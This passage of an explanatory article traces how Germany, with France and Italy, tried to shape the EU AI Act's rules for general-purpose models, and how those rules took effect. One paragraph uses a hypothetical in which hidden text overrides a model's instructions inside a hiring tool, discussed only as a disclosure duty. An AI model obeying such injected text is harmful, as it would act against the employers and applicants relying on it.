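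Brantner went further, telling the committee that the government had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the regulation, but had wanted the smaller ones to implement it through codes of practice. This is hard to reconcile with the non-paper of 18 November, which proposed codes for foundation models of all sizes and explicitly opposed a two-tier approach. Her description fits the compromise that negotiators were discussing by then much better.

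### The Commission's compromise and the German plan for standards

The Commission circulated its own proposal on 19 November, a day after the joint paper. The proposal replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and distinguished such models from general-purpose AI systems, according to *EU AI Act update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). The three governments had asked for a similar distinction.

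According to Taylor Wessing, the text would require providers of general-purpose AI models to document how their models work in model cards. Providers would have additional monitoring duties if their models posed a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that the Commission would at first measure by computing power. The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice, which providers could use to show that they complied with the Act. The text did not mention sanctions.

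Unlike the non-paper's code of conduct, a code of practice of this kind explains how to meet a duty that the law already imposes. In the case of the missing security results, the developer would at least have a statutory duty to produce a card, although the draft set no penalty for a bad one. The Commission thus adopted model cards and left out immediate penalties, as the three governments had proposed, but it made the cards a legal duty and kept the two tiers.

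Accounts differ on how much of the upper tier remained. TIME reported that the most powerful models would face only an additional non-binding code, while Meyer and Taylor Wessing described official monitoring. MEPs discussed the text with Commission and Council officials on 21 November and did not agree on it, though it became the new basis for the talks.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small AI companies, gave the joint paper a mixed reception on 30 November. It sided with the three governments against tiers based on computing power, but supported the spirit of the duties that model providers would owe to the firms building on their models. Without proper documentation, it argued, those firms might turn to the few developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal costs. The association therefore wanted a defined list of minimum requirements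 for developers.

Wissing was building on the non-paper when he called for standards bodies to regulate the models. In it, the governments had described European standards as a way to adapt to future developments and suggested giving standards bodies further mandates. In EU product law, legislators write a general requirement and the Commission asks these bodies to work out the technical detail. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirement. For the model card, the Act could require developers to disclose their security tests, and a standard could specify which attacks to try and how to report the results, so the developer in the example could no longer claim that its card was complete.

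This works only if the law contains a requirement for the standard to fill in. Otherwise, developers may ignore the standard. Wissing's plan therefore needed at least a brief statutory duty for model developers, which the non-paper had left unclear. Brantner's later account in the Bundestag minutes is consistent with this. She said the government had proposed transparency duties that codes of practice would specify at first and standards could specify later.

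The negotiators had not reached that point by the end of November. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes a technical meeting on 27 November at which Parliament's side was open to a code of conduct if it came with basic legal duties, such as supplying technical information. For models with systemic risk, Parliament's side wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact, and was considering letting a new AI Office examine the models. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

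Spain planned to put a revised mandate to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, on 1 December. Some of those involved were already openly considering finishing under Belgium's presidency in the new year, according to Table.Media, although the European elections in June left little time for that. Parliament's negotiators still treated 6 December as the deadline. They had told the IAPP in November that they had set aside the whole day and, if necessary, the night.

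## From the December deal to Germany's approval

The last trilogue opened on 6 December 2023 and produced a provisional agreement on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The deal imposed binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and stricter ones on providers of the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy had opposed both ideas three weeks earlier. Yet Franziska Brantner told the digital committee on 13 December that the result on foundation models was "very close" to what Germany had proposed, according to the Bundestag minutes. Reinhard Brandl thought most of the joint paper had been left out of the deal.

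### What the Act requires of model developers

The deal on models became Chapter V of the Act. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and tell the firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Brantner said the German government was critical of that exemption.

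Article 51 presumes a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the parameters or the tokens would put it above.

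Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat on the committee, pointed out that developers were moving towards smaller models and asked about counting users instead. Brantner replied that other criteria, possibly including user numbers, could also apply. The adopted Act does let the Commission designate a model below the threshold, based partly on how many users it has, and change the threshold.

Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against attack (Article 55). Until European standards exist, providers in both tiers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. An expert at a January press briefing by the Science Media Center (2024) welcomed the chance for companies to write codes that the Commission could declare generally valid, because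 this would bring in industry knowledge.

Under these rules, the developer that leaves its security results off a model card has no duty to red-team its model if the model is below the threshold. But it probably breaches Article 53 if it knows that hidden text can override the model's instructions and does not tell the maker of the hiring tool. Above the threshold, it must run adversarial tests and document them. In either case, the Commission can demand documents, examine the model and impose a fine, none of which the joint paper would have allowed at first.

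The joint paper would have gone further than the Act in one respect, because anyone could have read the model cards it proposed. Under the Act, the documentation goes to the authorities and to firms that build on the model, and only the summary of training content has to be public.

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Codes of conduct instead of "un-tested norms" | Binding duties for all providers, with a partial open-source exemption (Article 53) |
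| Two tiers | Rejected | Stricter duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations (Articles 51 and 55) |
| Documentation | A model card for each model, with no fixed list of contents | Technical documentation with set contents (Article 53, Annexes XI and XII) |
| Codes | Main instrument for governing models | A way to show compliance with legal duties (Articles 53, 55 and 56) |
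| Sanctions | None at first, possible later after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

### Was the result close to Germany's proposal?

The three governments lost on legal duties, tiers and sanctions. They did better on documentation and codes, although the Act made documentation compulsory and tied the codes to legal duties. Haziyev (2025), in *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, similarly concludes that the Act took up some but not all of the three countries' proposals, and that its documentation matches the idea of a model card without using the term. Haziyev also finds Germany's preference for regulating applications reflected in the Act's risk categories, but those categories date from the Commission's proposal of April 2021, eight months before Wissing took office.

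Brantner defended her claim by comparing the result with the original positions of Parliament and the Council, and said the paper had made a very noticeable difference. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry made the more modest claim that the initiative had left models less regulated than Parliament had first planned. The outcome was lighter than Parliament's text of June 2023, which according to Haziyev required outside experts to test every foundation model.

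Parliament had given up uniform rules more than three weeks before the joint paper, and Spain's draft of 5 November already had two tiers, with audits for the upper one. The final Act resembles that draft much more than it does the joint paper. The paper's most likely effect was the inclusion of codes of practice, which the Commission put into its compromise a day later. It may also have contributed to the loss of the audits, since Article 55 leaves providers to evaluate their own models.

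Thomas Jarzombek, another conservative MP, told Brantner that the deal was the "worst of both worlds" because it allowed some biometric surveillance and buried foundation models in bureaucracy. She answered that foundation models faced only transparency duties, carried out first through codes and later through standards, and that this was exactly what Germany had proposed. Her description fits only the lower tier of foundation models under the deal.

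Bitkom, which had endorsed the joint paper, did not see it reflected in the deal either. The day after the deal, Bitkom (2023) complained that the rules for generative AI went too far and intervened deeply in the technology. In another statement, it criticised the "rigid" requirements for general-purpose models and said the negotiators had made too little use of mandatory self-regulation and missed the chance to link the Act to the G7 code. Industry associations usually ask for fewer duties, but Bitkom's objections concerned the same points on which the joint paper had differed from Parliament. Brandl was therefore closer to the truth about the paper, though Brantner could fairly say that Parliament had not got its original rules.

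Some people who wanted regulation also disliked the details. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called the agreement extremely important but criticised parts of it, including its treatment of foundation models.

### A united government, until the text arrived

The German ministries presented themselves as united on 13 December. Brantner thanked the justice ministry and said that, although people always claimed the coalition only quarrelled, cooperation on this subject had been excellent. Wissing was more guarded. He told the committee that he could not give a final verdict because he had no written text, and that he did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. He said he would follow the matter constructively but not uncritically, and declined to speculate about details because people would quickly accuse him of wanting to reject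 the compromise.

In January that became a fair description of his ministry's position. But liberals also opposed the deal for reasons other than foundation models. On 12 January, Table.Media reported that the FDP in the European Parliament, led by the MEP Svenja Hahn, objected above all to the rules on biometric recognition in public spaces. Hahn accused the Spanish presidency of departing from the trilogue agreement on crucial points when it drew up the text. *Artificial intelligence*, Mangin's report for Agence Europe, says that at about the same time Paris and Berlin also wanted to revisit general-purpose AI because they feared strict rules would hurt their national champions.

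The text became public on 22 January, as KI Bundesverband's *Veröffentlichung des finalen Textes des AI Act* (2024) noted the next day. A week later the coalition still had no common position. According to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024), the SPD and the Greens supported the deal, the FDP and "particularly" Wissing's ministry resisted it, and the Chancellery had stepped in. Wissing was thus resisting a deal that the FDP-run justice ministry had helped negotiate.

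His resistance mattered because German governments usually abstain when the coalition partners cannot agree, and an abstention in the Council works like a vote against. The three countries behind the joint paper still needed a fourth to block the text. In January, press reports named Austria as a fourth country with reservations, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*.

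### Would failure have been so bad?

Before the December trilogue, Wissing seems to have been fairly relaxed about the Act possibly failing. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD told the committee that he had called such a failure "less dramatic" and had said that the important thing was to get the Act right. People have since read this to mean that no law would be better than a bad one. That is a natural reading, but Benkstein did not report him making that comparison. Her account is also second-hand, comes from a political opponent, and gives no date or publication for the remark.

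Still, nobody from the government disputed it. Brantner replied that Wissing was absolutely right that the result had to be good, and that it was better to keep negotiating than to accept a bad one. This position is milder than indifference to failure, because it assumes that the talks can continue. Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing on the regulation of AI* quotes Wissing making a similar point in Brussels, that "precision and international coordination take precedence over speed". He was speaking before a meeting with his EU counterparts, probably the telecommunications ministers' meeting of 5 December.

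Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, saw far more danger in letting the negotiations fail. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Vor der EU-Entscheidung zu KI* (2023), issued on 4 December, he warned that a collapse would amount to a declaration of bankruptcy by the EU, while the White House and Britain were both acting on powerful models. He held the federal government partly responsible because it was questioning agreements that negotiators had already reached. In the same statement, he also warned against overregulation.

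On 26 January 2024, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) argued on economic grounds against letting the Act fail. Many of its members were the kind of company that Wissing wanted to protect, and it disliked parts of the text, especially the definition of AI. But the KI Bundesverband (2024) asked whether failure might cause more collateral damage than the Act. The European elections and the formation of a new Commission would delay any second attempt, leaving ordinary companies unsure for months about the rules for AI products. The association doubted that a political signal justified this uncertainty. If the Act passed, it wanted quick clarifications and adjustments.

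This warning weakened Wissing's case. He had argued that bad rules would drive developers away, but a trade association of developers now considered the uncertainty of having no rules a serious risk too. Many in business and civil society also preferred a flawed law to none, Table.Media reported on 29 January.

### What Wissing gained

Wissing dropped his opposition the next day. In a statement quoted by Ersen, Rinke and Chambers (2024) in *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*, he said the wrangling over Germany's position had ended "with an acceptable compromise". He added that he had campaigned for rules friendlier to innovation and had secured improvements that would spare small and medium-sized businesses disproportionate requirements, but he gave no details. Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) reports that he also promised Germany would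 use "the maximum scope" to avoid double regulation when it implemented the Act.

The only specific request on record concerned medical devices, not foundation models. Wissing's spokesman told Politico, in a remark the IAPP repeated, that they had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to the use of AI in medical devices. If the Commission gave that assurance, it was not written into the Act. The version adopted in 2024 still listed the EU's medical device rules in Annex I, which makes AI in many such devices high-risk.

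One source told Agence Europe that the text had changed little in the final days, and another said that the definition of models with systemic risk had not changed. France, which dropped its opposition after Germany did, could at least point to regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, the explanatory part of a law. The updates were not entirely new, since Brantner had said in December that the threshold was adjustable.

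Some governments also got a declaration to accompany the agreement, and an unnamed source said it met their wishes. A declaration can influence how officials apply a law, but it does not change the law's text. Some of the improvements for smaller firms may date from earlier in the negotiations, when Germany had more room to bargain. But the available evidence suggests that the final dispute produced promises about implementation, not new rules.

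Political pressure explains Wissing's retreat better than any concession does. Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for Euractiv, described him as isolated from his coalition partners and forced to drop his reservations. According to a Table.Media caption, he had wanted a different Act but "was unable to get his way this time". The economy and justice ministries, not Wissing's, announced that Germany would vote yes.

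On 2 February the ambassadors in Coreper approved the text unanimously. Marco Buschmann, the FDP justice minister, called it a good day for innovation and fundamental rights. The economy ministry said the duties on models were limited and straightforward "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government" (BMWK, 2024). Parliament voted for the Act in March, and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May (KI Bundesverband, *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union*, 2024).

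### Wissing on the finished law

After the Act came into force in August 2024, Wissing told the German Press Agency that he would have liked a more innovation-friendly law, "but in the end, a compromise is better than no regulation at all". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks playing down the Act's possible failure, unless he meant only that a delay would be tolerable. His main worry had become legal uncertainty. He said that start-ups did not want to employ lawyers, and that developers would avoid Europe if they could never be sure they were complying with the law. The data protection authorities had raised much the same objection to self-regulation the year before.

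He also became more sceptical of self-regulation, at least in finance. In an interview with the magazine c't, published as Steiner's *Volker Wissing*, he recalled that people had once trusted banks to regulate themselves through competition, and that this had led to a system where nobody had to take responsibility. He did not fear a repeat with AI but thought governments had to learn from what happened with the banks. He wanted the state to understand the technology, oversee it and set up a certification system, with the Federal Network Agency as Germany's supervisor. He still opposed rules that would slow developers down.

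Wissing's promise to implement the Act lightly could do little for model developers. The Act is an EU regulation, so its duties apply directly, and Article 88 gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A lean German supervisor would help a company that makes a hiring tool, but not the company that developed the tool's language model. Germany was also slow to set up a supervisor, missing the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities because the coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*.

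### The model rules in force

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) argued that the law's success would depend partly on effective enforcement. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use its powers to investigate and fine model providers, a year after the duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

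The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it with input from companies, researchers and campaigners. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers, and a third, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, so developers can no longer decide what to include in a model card.

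OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies whose interests critics believed were behind the joint paper. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, as it would have been under the G7 code, but Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories and must show in another way that it meets them.

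In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council adopted on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026). The Commission's original proposal did not change the duties for models in Articles 53 and 55. The main changes concerned uses of AI. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

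Wissing had wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, but the rules for the technology took effect first. In December 2026, a company that releases a new language model already has legal duties, while the maker of a hiring tool has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it.
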